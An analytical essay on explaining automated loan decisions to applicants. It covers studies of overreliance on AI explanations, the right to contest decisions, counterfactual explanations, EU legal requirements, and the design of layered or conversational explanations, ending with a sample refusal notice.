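Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this better for the arguments than for the traces. Compared with the answer alone, the one-sided argument made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The trace made them accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. The two-sided explanation made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the summary had the same effects, but smaller.

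The researchers define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 percent, among people who saw no explanation, and lowest, at 40.9 percent, among those who saw both sides. Each acceptance rate in the table is based on only about 100 judgments, so chance could easily produce ten-point differences between groups.

Before each problem, participants also reported whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. Each cell in the next table shows the percentage of answers they judged correctly, followed by false trust.

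| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80 / 29 | 47 / 51 | 47 / 54 |
| Reasoning trace | 64 / 33 | 62 / 41 | 59 / 44 |
| Summary of the trace | 79 / 21 | 52 / 45 | 57 / 48 |
| Argument for the answer | 77 / 33 | 61 / 37 | 51 / 54 |
| Arguments for and against | 62 / 29 | 64 / 36 | 57 / 46 |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation or a short summary, presumably because they could check the system's answer against their own. The results for this group probably rest on few responses, since the researchers chose problems that most participants couldn't solve. The two-sided explanation was best for people who thought they might solve the problem. People who couldn't solve it depended most on the explanation. For them, the reasoning trace did slightly better than the two-sided explanation on both measures, although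 the paper recommends the two-sided explanation. Participants most often found the one-sided argument helpful, but it protected this group least, leaving them with about as much false trust as the answer alone.

The two-sided explanation may work because a strong objection is easier to find when the answer is wrong. A reader who sees only the case in favour can't tell whether there was a strong objection. But this advantage disappears if the model can write an equally convincing objection to a right answer.

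### Whose decision it seems to be

People who feel well informed may also feel less responsible for the decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The researchers deliberately made the AI right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw how each feature of the car had affected the AI's estimate. On average, each person changed 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones.

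People who saw explanations thought the AI was somewhat more transparent (a standardised coefficient of 0.19). Those who thought it more transparent also thought it more competent (0.80) and held it more responsible for the result (0.66). People gave up more right answers when they thought the AI more competent (0.27) or more responsible (0.33). Together, these two routes give perceived transparency an indirect effect of 0.43 on giving up right answers. Its direct effect was −0.26, meaning that among people with the same beliefs about competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer right answers. The total effect was 0.17. Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar split, in which information raised trust by making people feel informed but otherwise lowered it slightly.

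In the stopping model, an officer who holds the system responsible expects to bear less of the loss if the advice is wrong. The officer's threshold therefore falls and they stop checking sooner, even though the bank would lose just as much from wrong advice.

The study is better evidence about people's feeling that the AI was transparent than about the explanations themselves. The correlation between seeing an explanation and giving up right answers was only 0.105, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people. The larger numbers are all for relationships that start with how transparent people thought the AI was, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire after the task. Some participants may have followed the AI for other reasons and then described it as clear and competent to justify their choice.

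### Making satisfaction informative

A bank could test whether satisfaction with an explanation is evidence that the decision is right, much as doctors test a diagnostic tool. It would include some decisions it knows to be wrong, ask people whether the explanation was sufficient, and compare their answers for right and wrong decisions. Suppose 11 percent of refusals are wrong, as in the earlier example of 10,000 applicants. If 80 percent of people are satisfied with the explanation of a right refusal and 70 percent with that of a wrong one, then about 10 percent of the refusals that satisfy people are wrong, so their satisfaction is almost no evidence that a refusal is right. If only 20 percent are satisfied when the refusal is wrong, then only 3 percent of the refusals that satisfy people are wrong, and a satisfied applicant has a good reason to accept the decision. Most studies report the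 average level of satisfaction, which doesn't show this difference and would even be higher in the first case.

The second result is possible only if the explanation differs when the decision is wrong. If the bank shows an applicant the data it holds about him and the list includes somebody else's debt, he will notice. A general ranking of factors would be the same whether or not his refusal was correct, so even if he reads it carefully and is satisfied, his satisfaction isn't evidence that the refusal was correct.

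It would also help to have people use the explanation before they rate their satisfaction with it. An officer could predict what the system would do with a slightly different applicant, and an applicant could say what he would change before applying again. If the illusion of explanatory depth affects their ratings, people who can't do these tasks will report less satisfaction than they would have before trying, and those who are still satisfied will have better reason to be.

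Officers can also learn from experience, if the bank tells them which of the loans they approved went bad. Over hundreds of files, an officer may notice that a certain kind of explanation always seems convincing but is often misleading. The applicant will probably never find out whether his refusal was correct, so he can't learn how far to trust his own satisfaction with an explanation.

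## What a person needs to know to contest a decision

An applicant can't tell whether a decision was correct from how satisfied he is with the explanation, but he can still challenge a refusal if he knows enough to point to a possible mistake. Some philosophers and lawyers think an explanation is sufficient if it gives him a basis for a challenge, whether or not he trusts the system afterwards. A letter telling him that his file includes someone else's debt would meet this standard, although it would probably lower his opinion of the bank.

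*Contestability* is the degree to which a person can challenge a decision on stated grounds and have it reconsidered. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the evidence that should trigger a review from the stronger evidence that should overturn a decision. They ask only that an explanation provide enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error, so the person doesn't have to prove his case before getting a review.

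To contest a refusal, the applicant needs grounds more than confidence. If complaining takes 1 unit of effort and a reversal is worth 50, complaining is worthwhile when the chance of a reversal is above 2 percent. In the earlier example, 11 percent of refusals were wrong, so complaining would be worthwhile if the bank corrected every wrongful refusal. But if the bank corrects only one in ten when the applicant gives no grounds, his chance of a reversal is about 1 percent, and complaining isn't worth the effort. It is worthwhile if he can name the mistake and the bank nearly always corrects mistakes that people name.

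### Informed self-advocacy

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) is the main philosophical defence of a right to such information. She bases the right on what she calls *informed self-advocacy*, people's ability to represent their interests to those who make decisions about them and to pursue those interests within an institution. This includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

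Vredenburgh holds that people have a right to something if it protects an important and widespread interest from a threat, does so better than the alternatives, and comes at a tolerable cost. People can't realistically avoid employers, lenders and welfare offices, which have power over them and know things they don't. Such institutions are fair and legitimate only if the people subject to them can follow the rules and correct mistakes. Secret or unintelligible rules prevent this, whether a computer applies them or a clerk does. (Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a court executes a man who never learns the charge.)

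She doesn't think people need to know how a model processed their particular case. To hold a decision-maker to account, they need to know the relevant rule and the main reasons it's appropriate. To plan, they need the rule and some knowledge of what generally produces the desired result, such as what helps borrowers repay.

Vredenburgh argues that people need more than evidence of unfairness, although such evidence is easier to provide than an explanation. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests. Behm had bipolar disorder, but had received no bad reports about his behaviour in jobs after his diagnosis. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US agency that deals with discrimination at work. Most people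 who learned that they had scored "red" would not have realised that they had grounds for a complaint, because nobody had told them why employers thought the test was relevant.

A simple account of the rules may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be useless to non-experts. Writing a separate account for each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes a general description of the rules, along with free experts who help people use it. She quotes a state senator from Indiana, which had automated its welfare applications. People there received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form they had forgotten to sign.

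A general description of how a system works can be enough to show people that a decision is wrong. An Australian government algorithm checked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could see why their debt notices were wrong, even without individual explanations.

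### Objections to the right

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that institutions can fulfil a right to explanation. For some complex systems, nobody may be able to identify reliably which factors affected a decision. Even where somebody can, the applicant may need to know the reason for using a factor, and an automated system has no reasons of its own. In Taylor's example, a lender refuses a mortgage because the applicant lacks a long loan history. A long history might matter because it shows responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth, a less fair basis for refusal. Taylor also points out that the right would subject companies to much closer scrutiny than bank managers ever faced.

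Vredenburgh partly answers the point about reasons, because she wants the bank to give its reasons for the rule. If the bank can say only that people with short loan histories default more often, the applicant at least learns that the bank has no better justification. The point about scrutiny is less persuasive in lending, where US law already requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal.

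Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but argue that such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to one. Some of the most common errors fit their argument. For example, an applicant can find a stranger's debt wrongly listed in his file without knowing how the model works. But it is hard to know how often people do need an explanation. Complaint records would understate the number of cases, because people who lack an explanation often don't know they have something to complain about.

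Critics of this right mostly want someone other than the people affected to check automated systems. Taylor would judge the systems by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich. Others would have independent institutions approve them. Both proposals could improve a lender's decisions overall, but a refused applicant still wouldn't know whether his own refusal was a mistake. Huang and Grote object that the proposals leave individuals no role.

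### Five grounds of challenge

What the man with the home loan needs to know depends on what went wrong.

| Ground | What might have happened | What he needs |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact | His file contains somebody else's debt | The data the bank used |
| An irrelevant or unlawful factor | Being unmarried counted against him | The factors, their weight and the reasons for using them |
| A rule wrongly applied | The bank used his take-home pay where its rule specifies pay before tax | The rule and the figures the bank put into it |
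| Unequal treatment | Married applicants with similar finances got loans | Decisions about comparable applicants |
| Missing circumstances | He earned less than usual last year because he was ill | Someone at the bank who can consider new information |

Factual errors are the easiest to find. Huang and Grote recommend that lenders ask applicants to confirm that their records are correct and up to date, and rerun the application if they aren't.

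If a decision used an unlawful factor, a list of the factors may be enough to justify a review. US law bars lenders from discriminating by marital status, so an applicant who sees it on the list could ask why the bank's model uses it. An irrelevant factor is harder to challenge, because the applicant has to know what the bank takes it to show. The weight given to a factor can also be grounds for a challenge. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) describes an Oxford study in which 19 people thought aloud about automated decisions such as loan refusals. One participant accepted that a borrower's existing debts were relevant but thought the system had counted them "out of proportion".

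A list of factors may not show that a rule was misapplied. Imagine that the bank refuses anyone whose debt payments would exceed 36 percent of their income before tax. The applicant earns $3,069 a month before tax, and his payments would be $950, or 31 percent. If the system mistakenly uses his take-home pay of $2,450, it calculates 39 percent and recommends refusal. A letter naming "debt" and "income" as the main factors would be accurate, but he could find the error only if he knew the rule and saw the calculation.

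A person can almost never detect unequal treatment from their own case. In hiring, US authorities treat it as a warning sign if one group's success rate is 80 percent or less of the most successful group's. If the same test were applied to lending, approval rates of 60 percent for married applicants and 42 percent for unmarried ones would raise suspicion, since 42 is 70 percent of 60. The gap wouldn't prove discrimination, because the two groups may have different incomes. But no applicant could calculate the gap from their own letter, which is one reason Vredenburgh wants experts who hear from many people and can notice a pattern.

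Sometimes a decision is wrong for a particular person even though the data, the factors and the rule are all sound. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. The prediction makes sense for most vegans, who may get too little iron, but this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. The explanation helps him only because he knows about his illness and its effects. Participants in the study by Binns and colleagues raised similar objections. When the system compared an applicant with a past borrower who had defaulted, one participant pointed out that the borrower might have fallen terminally ill. Another complained that an automated system offered "no sense of negotiation".

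An applicant who objects that the bank doesn't know about his illness needs a way to appeal, and more information about the model won't help him. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations and appeals separately in an experiment with 267 people who read about loan decisions. Explanations made people feel that the lender had informed them more fairly, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating. So a bank probably can't make up for the lack of an appeal by giving a longer explanation or mentioning that an employee supervises the system. The experiment measured only how fair the process seemed, so it can't show which arrangement would lead to more successful appeals.

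Participants in that study also saw a tension between considering personal circumstances and treating everyone consistently. An officer who makes an exception for one applicant's illness has to be ready to make the same exception for the next applicant, who may not have thought to mention being ill.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

In an influential 2017 paper, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that counterfactual explanations can help people contest decisions as well as change future ones, because the explanations identify facts that contributed to the outcome. They are also easy to produce, and a lender can provide them without revealing how its model works. Most people can understand a sentence such as "You would have been approved with an income of $3,900 a month."

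The man with the home loan now knows that he is $831 short, which helps him reapply. Philosophers and computer scientists call this kind of help *recourse*. But he may not be able to identify any of the five grounds of challenge from the sentence. It would be equally true if the bank had counted his being unmarried against him or had compared his debts with the wrong income. If his file includes somebody else's debt, that debt may be the only reason he needs $3,900 instead of $3,000, and he couldn't tell this from the sentence.

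A counterfactual can expose an error by luck. If the bank had mistyped an applicant's income as $2,069 and told him that $2,900 would have been enough, he would know something was wrong because he already earns more than that. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a mortgage applicant learns what ratio of debt to income would have got her the loan and works out that hers is already lower. But this happens only if the bank varies the incorrect figure and the true figure meets the requirement. If the bank had told her to ask for a smaller loan, she would not have discovered the error.

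Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, so somebody has to choose which ones to give. Lenders usually look for small changes that the applicant can make. But an applicant who wants to challenge the decision often needs to know about features he can't easily change, such as his race, sex or age. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes. People's preference for counterfactuals after a loan refusal may therefore show only that they want to know how to get the next loan.

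Checking a decision for discrimination can require many counterfactuals. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an applicant would still have been rejected if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but not if she had been a white man. Checking every combination of changes to these two features takes three counterfactuals. For n features that each have only one alternative, it takes 2ⁿ − 1, or 31 for five features and 1,023 for ten.

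Even a complete list of the changes that would have reversed a decision can miss indirect discrimination. Suppose an unmarried man is refused a loan that he would have got with a co-applicant's income. Changing only "unmarried" to "married" on his form might not reverse the refusal, because the form would still show no second income. Yet a rule that favours second incomes will tend to favour married people. To decide whether that is unfair, one has to look at the rule and its effect on other applicants.

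Recourse also assumes that the two sides are cooperating and that the original decision was sound. In a challenge their interests conflict, so the bank may pick a counterfactual that gives the applicant nothing to object to. Requiring the bank to state the main reason wouldn't solve this, because an applicant whose race made the difference between refusal and approval has grounds for a challenge even if his income counted for more.

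Huang and Grote propose letting applicants put their own questions to the model, such as "Would I have been approved if I were married?" The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who asked enough might reconstruct the model or infer private information from its answers. Applicants may also not know what to ask. Behm, for example, knew about his illness but might not have connected it with a personality test. Huang and Grote, like Vredenburgh, therefore want caseworkers to help, though they admit that this makes counterfactuals much less economical. Their argument is purely philosophical, and an experiment would be needed to find out how many applicants would find an error with, say, five questions and a caseworker.

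### Explanations that discourage complaints

An explanation can also make people less inclined to complain. In *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023) studied systems that divide something among several people, such as space in a shared store. Their *contrastive explanations* compare the system's solution with the one a person wanted. For example, if Alice asks why the store has no room for her bed, the system works out what would change if her bed were included. It might find that Bob's bed would have to go, and that Bob values his at 4 points while Alice values hers at 2.

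In one study, 207 computer science students received results that were deliberately bad for them and rated how much they wanted to complain, from 1 to 5, before and after an explanation. One group got only an apology ("Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated"). A second group learned how much worse the alternative would be overall, and a third saw every change it would involve.

| Task | Before | After an apology | After the overall cost | After the full comparison |
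|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing storage space | 4.32 | 4.11 | 3.79 | 2.97 |
| Allocating tasks | 3.82 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 2.89 |
| Seating wedding guests | 4.42 | 4.15 | 3.77 | 3.42 |
| Planning vehicle routes | 3.89 | 3.64 | 3.29 | 2.85 |

In all four tasks, both kinds of contrastive explanation reduced people's wish to complain significantly more than the apology did, and they also did more to increase satisfaction with the result. In a second study of 40 students and graduates, the full comparison reduced the wish to complain more than a counterfactual did when people were sharing storage space, but not when they were seating guests.

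This may be a good result. The system had found the best solution by its own measure, so a complaint about its arithmetic would have failed, and Alice may reasonably give way when she learns that Bob needs the space more. But the students never saw a wrong solution, so the study can't show whether they would still have complained about one. The comparison also assumes the measure is the right one. Alice might object to adding up points at all, since people who exaggerate how much they value their furniture would get more space.

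Several of the researchers worked for the bank J.P. Morgan, and a bank has an obvious reason to want fewer complaints. Whether applicants should want fewer too depends on who stops complaining. In the earlier example, the bank refused 3,200 people, 350 of them wrongly. If 40 percent of both the rightly and the wrongly refused complain, the bank receives 1,280 complaints, 140 of them justified. An explanation that halves the rate in both groups cuts the total to 640, but also cuts the justified complaints to 70. If the explanation instead helped people see whether they had grounds, perhaps 10 percent of those rightly refused and 60 percent of those wrongly refused would complain. The bank would then receive only 495 complaints, 210 of them justified.

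To find out which happens, researchers would have to include wrong decisions, as they do when they measure overreliance.

Counterfactuals may have a similar calming effect. One participant in the study by Binns and colleagues approved of a loan refusal because the bank also told the applicant what higher income or smaller loan it would have accepted: "reject him, but give him alternatives". If the refusal had rested on a mistake, the alternatives would have distracted the applicant from it.

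### The legal minimum in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers several of the five grounds. Under Article 15, people can get a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, which helps them find wrong facts. If the decision was automated, they are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with the person's consent, the organisation must give the person at least the right to human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision".

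In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The rules on automated decisions can therefore apply even when a bank officer signs off on the loan.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to submit the information to the data protection authority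 or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

The court linked this right to the right to contest, since people can't effectively challenge a decision they don't understand. But it also suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result could be transparent enough. A lender may take this as permission to send only a counterfactual. If Huang and Grote are right, doing so would often defeat the court's purpose, and an applicant could reasonably argue that he is still owed the principles behind the refusal.

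Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including creditworthiness checks, and applies even if a human made the final decision. To use the right, a person must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't include a right of appeal.

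Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law came into force a few days earlier. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) reports that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties are in a different chapter of the act, so postponing them doesn't automatically postpone Article 86. But Article 86 depends on the act's definition of a high-risk system, and a lender could argue that it has no effect until the classification rules apply. For now, the GDPR gives a refused applicant a more certain basis for a challenge.

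These rules mostly entitle every applicant to the same minimum explanation, regardless of how much each one wants. Neither law obliges a bank to keep explaining until the applicant is satisfied. A common minimum suits the purpose of contesting a decision, because an applicant who feels no need for more information may still have an error in his file.

The minimum still depends to some extent on the recipient. A complete and accurate formula can fail the court's test because the customer couldn't understand it. People also need different facts to build a case. The explanation that gave Behm a strong complaint would have given a weak one to an applicant with the same test result but bad reports from past employers. The bank can't know in advance which applicants have been ill or which debts belong to somebody else, so beyond the minimum it has to let applicants ask for more.

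## Designing explanations for people who need different amounts

A bank whose applicants want different amounts of explanation can send them all the same text, tailor the text to what it guesses each one wants, or send a short text that readers can expand. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly asked people how they felt about the explanations. The experiments below don't show how many people would find a mistake in their own file.

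### One text for everyone

With a fixed explanation, the bank writes a template and its system fills in the figures. This is cheap and easy for lawyers to check, and applicants with the same finances get the same information. The design works only if one length of text can give demanding readers enough detail and still be short enough for everyone else.

Readers may tolerate longer explanations than designers expect. Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024), in *Why should I trust you?*, had 249 people use an invented website that recommended health plans. Some saw a 55-word explanation that listed the main factors, and others saw a 120-word one that also described the calculation. People who saw the longer text felt they understood slightly more and were no more tired, although the researchers had expected them to feel they understood less.

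A fixed explanation may also be easier to use than one that people can adjust. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues gave 64 people counterfactual explanations in a laboratory. One group got fixed settings, another got settings that the computer varied at random, and a third chose which features the counterfactuals could change and how much weight each had. Everyone could generate new counterfactuals repeatedly. The groups did not differ in satisfaction or in how well they understood when tested. People with fixed settings rated their own understanding highest, while those who chose their own settings found the task most demanding and frustrating. Many earlier experiments favoured interactive explanations, but Kölmel and colleagues point out that the interactive versions often also contained more information.

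The main weakness of a fixed text is that readers who still have questions tend to guess the answers. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a system that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three kinds of explanation, one at a time, and answered questions that went beyond what each explanation covered. They rarely noticed that the explanation didn't contain the answer. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the ones that mattered most. An applicant who reads that a shorter term would have got him the loan might conclude that the term was the bank's main objection, and never ask about his debts.

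### Fitting the text to the person

To fit an explanation to an applicant's style, the bank would have to infer that style from a questionnaire or from behaviour, such as how long he spent on earlier screens, and then send him a long or short version. This assumes that the inference is accurate, that it holds for this decision, and that the amount of explanation a person likes is the amount he needs.

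In *Study on Criteria for Explainable AI for Laypeople*, Zylowski surveyed 103 people in German-speaking countries, half of whom worked in IT. They gave 4.01 out of 5 to the statement that a system whose explanations they could adapt to their own needs would be optimal. They also said they would try many what-if cases before a difficult decision (4.27) but not before choosing a film (1.99). A system that learned their habits from film choices would therefore badly misjudge how much explanation they wanted for a difficult banking decision.

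*The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit proposal for fitting explanations to personality. It suggests giving full reasons to people high in openness to experience and short summaries to extraverts. In the study, 557 business students received an AI's recommendations on workplace decisions, with either a brief statement or six to eight reasons. Students who saw the reasons felt slightly less that the decision was their own (3.73 out of 5, against 3.84). The gap was wider among extraverts (3.70 against 3.91) and slightly reversed among students high in openness (3.95 against 3.89).

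They didn't test such a system, and it is unclear how it should treat someone who is both open and extraverted. Feeling that a decision is their own also matters to an officer, but it hardly matters to an applicant the bank has refused.

Weak links between traits and preferences would make the sorting inaccurate. Suppose that a trait correlates at 0.3 with how much explanation people want, and that the bank sends the long version to everyone above the median on the trait. If both follow bell curves, the share of people whom it sorts correctly is

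1/2 + arcsin(0.3)/π ≈ 0.60.

Tossing a coin would sort half of them correctly.

Even with perfect sorting, the main risk would remain that easily satisfied people get the least information for challenging a decision. Suppose that half of the 350 wrongly refused applicants from the earlier example are easily satisfied. With the long version, 40 percent of demanding readers find the mistake, as do 25 percent of the easily satisfied, who skim it. With the short version, only 5 percent of the easily satisfied find it. If everyone gets the long version, about 114 people find the mistake. If the bank gives the easily satisfied the short version instead, about 79 do, and the 35 who lose out are all people who wouldn't have complained about the explanation. A bank that adjusted its letters to raise satisfaction ratings could make this change and count it as an improvement.

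### Letting the reader open more

A system that uses *progressive disclosure* shows a simple explanation first and gives the details on request. Its designers don't need to know anything about the reader's personality, but the approach depends on people being able to tell when they need to read on.

*Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) compared two versions of a system that rates how positive a piece of writing is. The system bases its rating on 600 words that predict mood. One version showed only a gauge with the overall rating, while the other also coloured each word according to its effect on the rating. Before trying them, 74 people expected the coloured version to be more accurate. After writing about an emotional experience with each, they split 37 to 37 over which they would use again.

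Some people found the colours distracting. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the gauge thought it took the whole context into account, although both versions did the same calculation. The colours also made mistakes visible, and one person rejected the coloured version because it marked "isolated", the word for the most negative thought in the text, as unimportant.

In a second study, 12 students used the system while thinking aloud. Half saw the colours as they typed, and half had to press a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" after they finished. Several wanted to see only the few most emotional words. Springer and Whittaker suggest that people may benefit from simple feedback at first, which hides possible errors and helps them form a rough idea of how the system works. In a later experiment, they found that people were more likely to consult the details, and learned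 more from them, while they were working out how the system operates.

Hiding errors does little harm when people are rating their own mood, because they already know how they feel. But an applicant refused by a bank needs to see the errors. The bank can still explain its decisions in layers, as long as it doesn't use the first layer to hide mistakes.

Nizette and colleagues tested the button in a second experiment, with 235 people and an invented car insurance website. The explanation of the recommended policy was either 53 or 398 words long, and it appeared either automatically or when people clicked a button labelled "Read the explanation". People then rated how well they understood the system, from 1 to 5.

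| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shown automatically | 3.62 | 3.88 |
| Behind a button | 3.64 | 3.59 |

More detail made people feel they understood more only when the website showed it automatically. Nizette and colleagues had predicted that giving people control over the explanation would strengthen the effect of detail. They suggest that people find the information more of a burden when they have to manage it themselves. A simpler possibility is that some people never pressed the button to see the explanation, so its length couldn't affect them. The researchers advise companies to offer more detail or more control, but not both, although they also recommend "read more" buttons.

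In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) used a property recommendation system to test how much detail to give and whether to reveal it in steps. Their published abstract reports that people preferred detailed explanations even though these took more mental effort. Revealing the information in steps made people feel they had learned more but didn't reduce the effort. Anik's web page about the same experiment, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, gives the opposite results for both preference and effort. The published abstract is the more reliable source, but the experiment had only 32 people in four groups, so neither account is strong evidence.

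Readers can also stop too soon. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) points out that people who explore explanations alone may not learn what they need, and that the order in which they see the explanations affects how they interpret them.

### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot lets people ask for each further piece of explanation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. One group got only the advice. The others could also look at explanations through a dashboard or one of three chatbots. The first chatbot offered set questions, the second adapted these to the factors each person had called most important, and the third ran on GPT-4 and accepted any question.

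| Source of explanations | Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Chatbot with set questions | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Adapted chatbot | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 62 |

Every way of exploring explanations made people more likely to give up a right answer, and the GPT-4 chatbot had the largest effect. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots improved people's understanding, but the paper's tests don't support this, and people with the GPT-4 chatbot were the worst at naming the factors that had influenced the AI. The adapted chatbot adjusted the conversation to people's reasons rather than their style, and showed no clear advantage over the ordinary one.

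*Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) uses an imaginary traveller to illustrate how people in conversation with a system may be unable to tell whether it is giving the true reason for a recommendation or one it made up to suit them. They may trust fluent answers that they have no way to check.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports average trust of 4.22 out of 5 when people received interactive explanations of loan decisions and 2.98 when they received no explanation. But the study had only 15 participants in four groups, so it is at most a reason to run a larger one.

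The most useful result for designers comes from the second half of the study by Xuan and colleagues. Their nine interviewees often kept their mistaken beliefs both after seeing all three explanations on a dashboard and after using a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. The researchers then built a chatbot that first tells people why the explanation in front of them can't answer their question, and then gives them one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising what an explanation doesn't cover. The study did not test whether they became better at spotting wrong decisions.

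A bank that replaced its letters with a chatbot would also want to know when applicants stop asking questions. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that little evidence yet exists on how the form of a chatbot's feedback affects when people stop.

### A minimum for everyone, and its costs

A bank can send everyone the same minimum explanation, with enough information to start challenging a decision, and let them choose how much more to read. Everyone then gets that minimum even if the bank misjudges their personality.

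Each item the bank adds makes readers more likely to miss the others. The 398-word insurance explanation didn't make people feel they understood less, but the participants were paid and expected questions about it. A figure that might be wrong is more useful in the minimum explanation than a general description of the system.

The bank also has to confirm that the stated reasons are the real ones, calculate error rates, and handle more challenges. If the notice prompts 300 extra half-hour reviews a year, they will take 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of one officer's time.

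Disclosing the rules has drawbacks too. An applicant who knows that a co-applicant's income would get the loan approved could name a cousin who doesn't intend to repay it. This matters less when people can meet a rule only by becoming safer borrowers, for example by paying off a debt. Disclosure can also harm third parties. If an applicant's file contains a stranger's debt, a fully detailed notice would reveal the stranger's finances, so the bank should give the lender and the amount but not the account number.

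### A sample notice

The following notice uses the home loan applicant's details and two of the counterfactuals from the study by Schoeffer and colleagues. The rest is invented, including the mistake of listing somebody else's car loan as the applicant's.

#### *First layer: the decision, the main reasons and how to challenge it*

> We have decided not to give you a home loan of $71,000 over 480 months. Our lending system recommended refusal, and a loan officer agreed. Our main reasons are that only one person would be repaying the loan, and that your income of $3,069 a month already has to cover $310 a month on a car loan. Please check these figures. If one is wrong, or if we should know something else about your situation, call us or return the enclosed form by 30 November. You don't have to prove anything at this stage. A different loan officer will review your application. The form also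 has the number of a free advice service. If the figures are right, you may want to reapply. Our system would have recommended approval for a term of 408 months or less, or with a co-applicant earning $800 a month or more.

#### *Second layer: the data and factors (shortened here)*

| Information | What we have | Where we got it | Effect on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your income | $3,069 a month | Your payslips | Against |
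| Co-applicant's income | None | Your application | Against |
| Existing debts | Car loan from Northgate Motor Finance, $310 a month | Credit agency | Against |
| Length of loan | 480 months | Your application | Against |
| Property | In a city | Your application | Against |
| Credit history | Good | Credit agency | In favour |
| Marital status | Unmarried | Your application | Slightly against |

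> This list covers only your application. It doesn't show how we treat other applicants or what would happen if one of these facts changed.

#### *Third layer: the general rule, error rates and known gaps*

> Our system uses our past loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to miss payments. It recommends refusal if the estimate is above 20 percent. When we last checked 10,000 decisions, 5 percent were wrong. The error rate was 11 percent among refusals and 40 percent among decisions about people with irregular incomes. We estimated the errors among refusals by lending to a small random sample of people the system would have refused. The system has no information about illness, a recent change of job or whether you pay your rent on time. It can't detect a debt that a credit agency has put in the wrong person's file.

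The counterfactuals in the first layer give ranges rather than single values because, in an experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), only those with ranges significantly improved both understanding and trust compared with no explanation. The bank has to check that each counterfactual holds across the whole range, because a complicated model might approve a term of 408 months and refuse one of 300.

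A US bank would be reluctant to admit using an unlawful factor such as marital status, so a duty to list every factor would give it a reason to remove that one from its model.

### Three ways of reading it

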